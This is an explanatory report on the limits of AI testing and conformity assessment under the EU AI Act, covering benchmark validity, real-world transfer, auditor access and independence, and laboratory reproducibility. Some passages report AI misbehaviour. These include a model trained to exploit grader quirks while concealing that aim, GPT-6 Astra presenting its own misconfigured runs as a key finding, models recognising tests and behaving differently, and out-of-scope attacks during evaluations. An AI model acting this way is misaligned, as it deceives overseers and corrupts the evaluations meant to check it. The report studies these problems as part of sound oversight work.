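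The EU's on-road emissions tests show how much less precise a test can become when it is made more realistic. Weather, traffic and portable instruments make the results vary. At first, a new car model could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. From 2020 the factor for new models was 1.43, and the extra 43% was an allowance for measurement uncertainty. A car could therefore exceed the limit by two-fifths and still pass, but a car that emitted 15 times the limit would fail. The EU also kept the laboratory test because it compares two cars more precisely when their makers haven't gamed it.

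## Whether test results carry over to real use

Even if the recruitment program has never seen the test items, nobody tuned it to the suite, and it passes at the first attempt, the result can mislead an employer. The test may measure something other than the quality the employer cares about, or it may measure the right quality under conditions unlike those in which the employer uses the program.

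### Wrong quality or changed conditions

The first problem is construct validity, or how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' investigation of software that scored highly at detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and the software had learned to spot the tube. Its performance fell by more than 20% when the researchers removed the images with drains. Patients with a drain already have a diagnosis, so the software worked best on the people who least needed it. Testing it on a million such images would have put a precise upper limit on its error rate for that mix of patients, but would not have shown how often it failed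 on untreated patients.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that psychologists use. Scores on different tests of the same quality should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should do so more strongly than with scores on tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). Some safety benchmarks do badly on the second check. Ren and colleagues, whose study Eriksson's team reviewed, found that scores on several widely used safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a model's general ability. A developer can then present a gain in ability as a gain in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

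The result of a valid test may not hold when conditions change. For example, a test suite might contain 1,000 CVs, half of them from suitable applicants. A program that judges 90% of each half correctly would shortlist 450 suitable people and 50 unsuitable ones, so 90% of the shortlist would be suitable. If an employer then received 1,000 applications, only 50 of them from suitable people, the program would shortlist 45 suitable applicants and 95 unsuitable ones with the same error rates, and only 32% of the shortlist would be suitable.

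Reweighting the results can correct for a known change like this one. It would not help with the chest drains, because the X-ray test needed different images.

### What reviewers found in published benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of construct validity in language-model benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. A group of 29 experts kept 445 of these and answered 21 questions about each benchmark.

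| What the benchmark's article did | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality it measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned qualities whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. Many benchmarks also used items chosen because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of exam questions written for pupils without calculators, which use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those questions is weak evidence of how it handles numbers that make the arithmetic harder.

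These counts are rough. When two experts reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A benchmark can also measure the right thing even if its makers never wrote down the evidence. Researchers built most of these benchmarks to compare models, not for regulatory use, but a suite built from published benchmarks has their weaknesses too. The first version of COMPL-AI was largely built this way.

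Eriksson and colleagues covered more kinds of problem but quantified less. They gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 by following the references and citations of well-known critiques, and sorted the criticisms into nine groups. They included only work that mainly criticised benchmarks, so their review identifies problems but can't show how common they are. One study they cite compared the AI tools clinicians said they wanted with the available clinical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the clinicians' needs, and none covered the most urgently requested tasks.

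Readers often cannot find out what the test conditions were. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scores papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations. Eight papers on benchmarks for agents averaged 0.38, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight fully specified the software environment in which the agents ran. Ghaderi did the scoring alone and in one pass, so a second reader might produce different averages. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published verdicts on a few benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists one as verified, three as flawed, and four others as having too little information to judge.

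Moritz Hardt, who helped design the Ladder leaderboard and has written a book on benchmarks, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

### Medical software before and after it reached patients

Medicine has some of the best comparisons between test and use, because hospitals record what happened to the patient. Epic, which makes hospital records software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By the company's figures, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found that it did so 63% of the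 time. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven of every eight alerts were false.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) later reported a likely reason. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted, but only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, when the count was limited to predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. As in the chest drain example, the model apparently scored well by recognising what staff already knew, in this case by picking up signs that doctors suspected sepsis.

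Google's eye-screening software detected diabetic eye disease very well in studies on stored photographs, but conditions in clinics made it harder to use. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor et al., 2020) describes observations of nurses using it in 11 Thai clinics. The software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough. A slow internet connection also held up the queue. The software's ability to detect disease did carry over, however. In a later trial with 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), it found 91% of the sight-threatening cases, while specialists who looked at the same images found 85%.

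With chatbots, one condition that changes between testing and real use is the user. Bean also led an experiment, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), in which 1,298 people in Britain worked through ten medical scenarios. Given the full scenario, the language models alone named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would. Some users left out important details, and some did not take up a correct suggestion. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but a test without users will not show whether the models do.

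The most encouraging case is breast screening. In 2019, researchers compared software called Transpara with 101 radiologists on 2,652 stored examinations and found it about as accurate as the average radiologist. The Swedish MASAI trial then randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without a later version. In its final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the rate of cancers found between screening rounds, which screening should have caught, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be chance, but the trial gives good evidence that the software did no worse while sparing radiologists a large part of their reading. Few AI products have been studied both on a test and for the harm that occurs in real use.

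### Face recognition at the boarding gate and in the street

NIST's face evaluation tests matching software on stored photographs, whereas an airport system also depends on cameras, queues and the staff who use the equipment. The US Government Accountability Office (2020) reported in *Facial Recognition* that the system for checking air passengers leaving the United States correctly matched 98% of travellers in an operational test, against a target of 90%. This is close to NIST's result in a 2021 simulation of boarding a flight, in which the seven best algorithms identified at least 99.5% of passengers at the first attempt.

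The cameras, however, captured a usable photograph of only about 80% of travellers, against a target of 97%, partly because airline staff sometimes boarded people without using the system. The laboratory result held for matching, which the laboratory had tested, but multiplying the capture and matching rates gives about 78 travellers in 100 whom the system both photographed and matched.

London's police use live face recognition, in which cameras scan a crowd for people on a watchlist, and their results can be compared with an earlier test. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (2023) sent about 400 volunteers through real police deployments for its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. At one threshold, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers and would have raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 names. The Metropolitan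 Police, using a stricter threshold, later reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. That is about one in 300,000, so the test, if anything, overestimated the rate of false alerts.

Eight of those ten people were Black. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the number also depends on who walked past the cameras. The police figures also cannot confirm the 89%, because when the system fails to recognise a wanted person, that person walks on and nobody records the mistake. Rejected job applicants similarly disappear from an employer's records.

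### Two models that tied on an index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) compared these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, graded by hand against the standard Epoch sets for its employees. No model met the standard on any task, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, a difference the index did not show.

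A benchmark index can miss mistakes that matter in real use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to favour tasks that are easy to grade, and this mistake was noticed only because someone who knew the work read the result. An overall index can also hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts that model slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but behind it on software engineering (164 to 167).

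Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks, all from one workplace. Epoch also drops a task once a model can do it acceptably, as it did with making basic charts, so the remaining tasks are harder than Epoch's work as a whole. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which also tested professional work, puts the two models in the opposite order. It used 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as law and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its poor results in software engineering. A law firm should therefore be as careful with Epoch's 17 points as with the index.

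One way to narrow the gap between test results and real use is to take test tasks from paid work. Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* explains that the Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, while some rival benchmarks use tasks that experts devised. People judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.2 scored far higher on Humanity's Last Exam, so an exam score does not measure the share of a job that a model can do.

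### An emotion recogniser that passed

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) carried out a full assessment of the software in an art installation. The software detects emotion from a webcam image of the viewer's face and changes the film according to that emotion. They used a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer.

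The assessment covered two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness. Lack of time ruled out others that also carried medium risk. The baseline model, a reconstruction of the original software, classified emotions as anger, fear, calm or surprise and was right 53.88% of the time. Closer testing showed that its average confidence was only about 27%, when assigning equal probability to all four emotions would give 25%. The accuracy figure in the documentation had not revealed this. The training images had no information on age, sex or ethnicity, so nobody could check for fairness.

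Autischer and colleagues built a larger model, added images and used software to label the faces by group. The new model reached 68.19% accuracy, above the catalogue assessment's minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 78.7%. They took this as a sign of reliability. But if 78.7% is the average over all test images, the model's confidence is now higher than its accuracy justifies.

The model's accuracy differed by 3.56 percentage points between women and men and by up to 7.85 points between ethnic groups, and these gaps were judged acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 45.61%. This was left unfixed because no more training images of older people were found and the installation is mainly for a younger audience. According to the paper, the problem would have to be solved before the model could be certified for other uses. The pass therefore depends heavily on the intended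 purpose. The same model would fail in a care home if the 60% minimum applied to the residents.

Another problem, which better data would not solve, is that the labels in such image collections mostly record which emotion a face appears to show. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019), a review of the research, found that people scowl in less than a third of the cases in which they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons. A model could therefore match every label and still be wrong about what people feel. Such errors do little harm in an art installation, but a good deal if a security guard acts on them.

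Autischer and colleagues say that their exercise does not establish compliance with the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, the Act's own assessment procedure is separate, and they were judging their own system. The exercise was still useful to them because it helped them find defects they could fix.

### Keys that worked and were not safe

Cryptographic testing has also missed a serious fault, even though every question in it has a right answer. RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature, relies on two large secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and anyone who can work out the primes from it can forge the owner's signature. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that a software library in chips from the German company Infineon chose its primes badly, a flaw that became known as ROCA.

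To save time, the library used only primes of a special form. The numbers were prime, and the keys encrypted, decrypted and signed correctly. But there were far fewer possible primes than there should have been, and their pattern was visible in the public number. Dividing that number by 11, for instance, always left a remainder of 1 or 10, whereas a normal key can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. The researchers estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 years of processor time, which an attacker could spread over thousands of rented computers for some tens of thousands of dollars. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards.

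Many of the chips had certificates under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. ACVP-style test vectors check whether a product computes correctly. These products did, but the flaw made them insecure. Once people knew what to look for, they could check a key for the flaw almost instantly. In the Common Criteria evaluations, experts also examined the design, but that did not expose the flaw either.

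A name test on the recruitment program has the same limit. The program would pass even if it marked down everyone with a two-year gap in their CV, which would mostly affect women who had taken time off to look after children.

### What makes a result more likely to carry over

Systems whose test results held up in real use usually had a narrow purpose. Matching a traveller with a passport photograph or finding cancer on a mammogram is much the same task in a test as in real use. A broad purpose such as "helping with research" covers so many tasks that two models can score the same on one selection of tasks and very differently on another.

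The test items also have to resemble the inputs the system will receive in use, including bad photographs and muddled questions. In the Thai clinics, the system turned away many cases without giving an answer, so a representative test must count such cases too.

Even then, somebody has to measure how the score relates to harm, as the MASAI trial did for one product. For a shared suite, this would mean checking whether recruitment programs with better scores reject fewer suitable people, which requires evidence from outside the suite.

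Article 60 of the AI Act could supply such evidence, because it lets providers test a high-risk system on real people before it goes on the market. It originally covered only Annex III uses, but a 2026 amendment extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, and in most countries the plan counts as approved if the authority does not object within 30 days. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests, and can withdraw at any time. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

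For vehicles, aircraft and machinery in Section B, the new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests, expressly to check conformity with Articles 8 to 15. A state that allows them must adopt a framework and notify the Commission first, and the provider must agree a plan with the authority. Most of Article 60's safeguards apply, but not the condition about reversing decisions, presumably because some actions, such as an emergency stop on a motorway, cannot be reversed.

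The Ghent firm could use Article 60 to test its program with three employers, who ask applicants for consent and collect 3,000 applications. The program scores all of them, and recruiters assess every application without seeing the scores. The firm then counts how many applicants the program would have rejected even though the recruiters found them suitable. This avoids the problem of missing data on rejected applicants, since a person has assessed everyone. However, the count assumes that the recruiters are right, so a second person needs to assess a sample of the applications. In a second stage, the firm could show some recruiters the scores to see whether they correct the program's mistakes or follow them.

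If the firm also ran a shared suite on the same version, it would have one pair of figures, a test score and a rate of wrongful rejection. Estimating how strongly the two are related would take many such pairs. With ten providers and an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 0.34 to 0.95, or from a weak link to a very strong one. Applicants who consent may also differ from those who refuse.

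Someone would have to collect both real-world test results and shared suite scores to compare them. Article 60 requires providers to report the final outcome of a real-world test to the market surveillance authority, but it does not require them to publish the outcome or to run a shared suite on the version they tested.

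## Whether outside testers see enough and are independent

An outside tester who sends CVs to the recruitment program and reads the scores can discover that it marks down applicants over 55. To find out why, the tester usually needs the training data, the program's internal values or a conversation with the people who built it. The provider controls most of the access to these and often pays the tester.

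### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column applies them to the recruitment program.

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the tester chooses | How often the program errs on those CVs, and whether a different name changes the score |
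| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible output | Which small changes to a CV are most likely to flip the result |
| White-box | The whole system, including its parameters and the ability to retrain it | Which internal features drive the score, and whether a little more training brings out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the provider's own test results | Whether test CVs leaked into the training data, and which faults the provider already knew about |

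Interviews with staff would fit in the last row.

Black-box testers can easily miss rare, deliberate or strange failures. Suppose an engineer trained a CV-screening program to give top marks to any CV containing a certain odd phrase. Testers can't try every possible CV, so they would find the phrase only by luck, whereas someone with the training data might find it in an afternoon. Black-box access also hides what each part of a system does. If a filter catches a chatbot's dangerous answers, the tester sees only refusals and can't tell what the model would write if someone bypassed the filter.

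Providers fear that wider access would let their models leak. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets testers run any analysis on a model but not copy its parameters. Testers could also work in secure rooms.

The paper reviews other people's research and does not compare testers with different levels of access. Three of its 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies and would benefit from more access. Two later experiments tested the claim more directly, and their results support different conclusions.

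In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known quirks of the automatic grader used in its training, even when users would not want the result. They then asked four teams, without telling them this, to look for anything worrying. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. This supports Casper and colleagues, but one failure is weak evidence. The fourth team also lacked both the parameters and the data, so we can't tell which mattered.

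*AuditBench* (2026) used 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Tools that read a model's internal values sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only queried the model. Access to parameters evidently helps testers little if they lack good methods for using it. Under Annex VII, notified bodies get documents and data readily but parameters only as a last resort, and neither experiment is a strong reason to reverse that order.

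*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum for an informative audit. Outputs are evidence about the system itself, whereas documents may describe only what the provider meant to build, and the same method works on any kind of model. But the paper overstates its case when it says the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. For example, a model may recognise a test and behave differently, or the tester may be connected to a different product from the one people use.

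### Testing through the wrong door

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the test for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten.

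Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of their testing through its developer API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had found Claude's API and web answers comparable in a separate internal check.

The strength of that reply depends on how many answers the testers compared. If they compared 50 from each version and Claude got a third wrong both times, the true error rates could still differ by about 18 percentage points. Comparing several hundred from each would make that margin considerably smaller. Anthropic's objection is also incomplete, since the company said only that safeguards "may" have been off and did not show that the website did better.

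Testing through the API can give different results from testing on the website. Anthropic had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve answers to people who ask how to vote, and a tester who connects through the API does not normally get those instructions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes building registration deadlines and polling places from the organisation Democracy Works into ChatGPT. Someone who tested the underlying model through an API would presumably miss that information too.

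A product can also change during the test. Google's AI began to replace its written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, midway through the study behind States United's *AI and Elections*. It did this more often for election questions than for others. An error rate averaged over the whole study would not accurately describe the product either before or after the change.

API results can still be useful. A firm that builds its own voting assistant on Claude uses the API, so the API test may be more relevant to that firm. But the AI Act concerns the finished system with its intended purpose. A tester should therefore use the same route as the system's users, or get a list of the safeguards missing from the route tested and check a sample of answers on both routes.

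### What evaluators found with closer access

The clearest evidence on what outsiders miss comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's own models.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, which anyone could observe.

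*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of a report that Anthropic had published in August with parts removed. The examples withheld from the public led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than good safeguards.

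In a third, much more extensive assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up its research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

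*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what the private version of Anthropic's report added. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was not false, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close the estimate was to a doubling.

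In all three cases, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. Closer access changed METR's view of why the risk was low and how much margin there was. If risk is low because a model's abilities are limited, it may not stay low for the next model. The three cases involve only one evaluator and one company, and they can't show how often closer access would overturn a verdict.

### The terms on which evaluators work inside AI companies

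The earlier reviews depended on Anthropic's goodwill. For the October review of the misalignment section, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it did neither. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports, but it can require redactions.

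METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had occurred, and say whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the central estimate and have to trust METR. Companies don't always redact this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

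OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

These arrangements are voluntary and are not conformity assessments under the AI Act. METR's agreement that a risk is low creates no presumption of conformity and does not replace a notified body's certificate. A notified body has legal rights of access and can refuse a certificate, but it must keep what it learns confidential. Unlike a notified body, embedded evaluators can tell the public what they think, but the company decides whether to invite them back.

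Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

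METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the work, apart from free use of its models, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but other pressures remain. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR could not insist on it. METR still published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Gyges is right about the lack of authority, but an evaluator without authority can still provide useful information.

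### Providers that choose and pay their assessors

Hartmann and colleagues classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the developer. A first-party audit is internal, a second-party audit is done by a contractor, and a third-party audit is done by someone who has no contract with the developer. Although EU law calls the work of notified bodies third-party assessment, most of them are second parties by this definition, because the provider normally picks the body, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. Jacobs and colleagues note that much of the criticism of the Act's system concerns this contractual relationship.

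A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much payment can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned auditors at random to one group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less.

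The experiment changed several things at once, so the repeat measurements may have contributed as much to the improvement as the payment did. European notified bodies are also supervised more strictly than these auditors were. Still, the result gives reason for concern about letting providers choose their own assessor.

Europe's best-known failure of outside assessment involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP hired the German notified body TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants, and a French court later convicted the company's founder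 of fraud.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case (C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court also held that the notified body's role was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law whether a patient could claim damages.

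The ruling interpreted the medical device law of the time, which the EU has since tightened. Notified bodies must now visit device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of products. Annex VII of the AI Act has no equivalent rule. Software also makes PIP's kind of fraud easier, because there are no physical materials to hide from inspectors. The maker of the stadium cameras could submit one version of its program and ship another. The notified body can easily check for this by buying a camera like any other customer and comparing the program's checksum with that of the certified version.

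### Accreditation, liability and supervision

Defenders of the system reply that notified bodies answer not only to their clients. According to Jacobs and colleagues, national accreditation bodies assess and monitor these private companies. The authority that designated a notified body can restrict or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can investigate doubts about its competence. Article 31 of the AI Act requires the body to be independent of the provider, take no part in designing or selling such systems, and carry liability insurance. A large testing company also has thousands of other clients who pay for its good reputation.

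These are real restraints, but PIP passed its audits while its assessor was under official supervision. Liability claims also take years. Schmitt lost in the German courts in 2017, but in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light, a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The threat of liability is weaker still for most AI systems. A woman with a ruptured implant knows that something has gone wrong, but a rejected job applicant seldom has reason to suspect the software or whoever certified it.

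Supervisors could repeat measurements, as was done in Gujarat. An authority could run the same held-out suite on systems that different notified bodies had certified, then look more closely at the body whose clients' systems did worst. For a fair comparison, the systems would have to be of the same kind. This is one of the better uses for a shared test, because even an incomplete test can reveal an assessor who lets obvious faults through.

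Hartmann and colleagues also propose opening the systems to outsiders who have no contract with the provider. They contrast the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms. The AI Act gives researchers, journalists and campaign groups no comparable right. A union that suspected the recruitment program of rejecting older applicants would have to buy access to it, if the firm were willing to sell, or ask an authority to step in.

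### Whether two laboratories get the same result

An honest laboratory with full access can still get a different answer from the one next door. Laboratories in other fields look for this through interlaboratory comparisons, in which an organiser sends the same sample to all of them and compares what they report. A common measure is

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*,

where *x* is one laboratory's result, *X* the accepted value and *σ* the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A *z* above 3 or below −3 normally means that the laboratory has to find out what went wrong. Suppose ten laboratories test the same version of the recruitment program with paired CVs. If the accepted mismatch rate is 1.0% and *σ* is 0.2 percentage points, a laboratory that reports 1.8% has a *z* of 4.

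Some disagreement between laboratories is due to chance. Under the earlier limit of 20 mismatches in 2,000 pairs, a program with a true mismatch rate of exactly 1% has about a 56% chance of passing. Two laboratories that each draw their own pairs and make no mistakes would therefore reach opposite verdicts about half the time. At a true rate of 0.5%, they would almost never disagree. An organiser should therefore compare scores as well as verdicts, and begin by giving every laboratory the same pairs. Any large difference must then come from how the laboratories ran the test or from randomness in the program itself.

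In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in the first joint exercise of their international network. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. They found that small differences in method could change the scores, even though they had planned the work together.

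In the second exercise, led by Singapore, participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models in ten languages. Both people and a language model judged the answers, and the reliability of the automatic judge varied. The participants called for clearer instructions to human judges and for translations that fit the local culture, since a harmful request may no longer sound harmful when translated literally. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. The institutes mainly studied the testing method rather than the models' results because they considered agent testing too new.

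In the UK AI Security Institute's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, a more explicit instruction about internet access reduced the rate of attacks outside the permitted scope from 12% to 0.4%. Two laboratories that each used a different one of these instructions would have reported very different rates for the same model, and each result would have been accurate for the instruction used.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Notified bodies under the AI Act do not yet share a test procedure for most systems. Until several of them have tested the same system and explained any differences in their results, a provider that fails with one could reasonably wonder whether another would have passed it.

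## What audits of the organisation and monitoring in use add

Even if ten laboratories agreed about the recruitment program, their results would apply only to the version they tested. Jacobs and colleagues, of the German accreditation body, argue that for many AI systems such results cannot show whether the system conforms. An assessor also has to examine the organisation behind the system, and someone has to monitor the system in use.

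### Why one inspection may not be enough

Some AI systems keep learning after the sale, so a system that an assessor examined in March may behave differently in October. Others are opaque, and nobody can predict well how they will treat an unusual case. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that examining such a product once is inconclusive, and that a good deal depends on how the provider handles changing or unforeseen behaviour. The assessor therefore has to examine the provider's quality management system (QMS).

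A QMS sets out what a company intends to do. It takes time to see whether its staff follow it and whether a changing system still meets the requirements, so Jacobs and colleagues also consider continuous surveillance essential. One danger they mention is a skewed feedback loop. Suppose the recruitment program retrains every month on whom employers hired, and it scores applicants over 55 one point too low. Employers interview and hire fewer of them, the next training data contain fewer successful older applicants, and the gap widens. Before the sale, a tester might have found the one-point gap and accepted it.

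Annex VII largely meets both demands. But Annex VI, the route for most Annex III systems, requires no outside surveillance, so the Ghent firm monitors its program alone.

The argument for audits and monitoring is stronger for systems that change than for opaque ones. NIST measures the error rates of face recognition software without looking inside it, and statistical upper limits on failure rates are valid for opaque programs too. But no test can show how next year's version will perform, or how the system will handle next year's applicants. Even if a program never learns after the sale, the CVs it receives will change.

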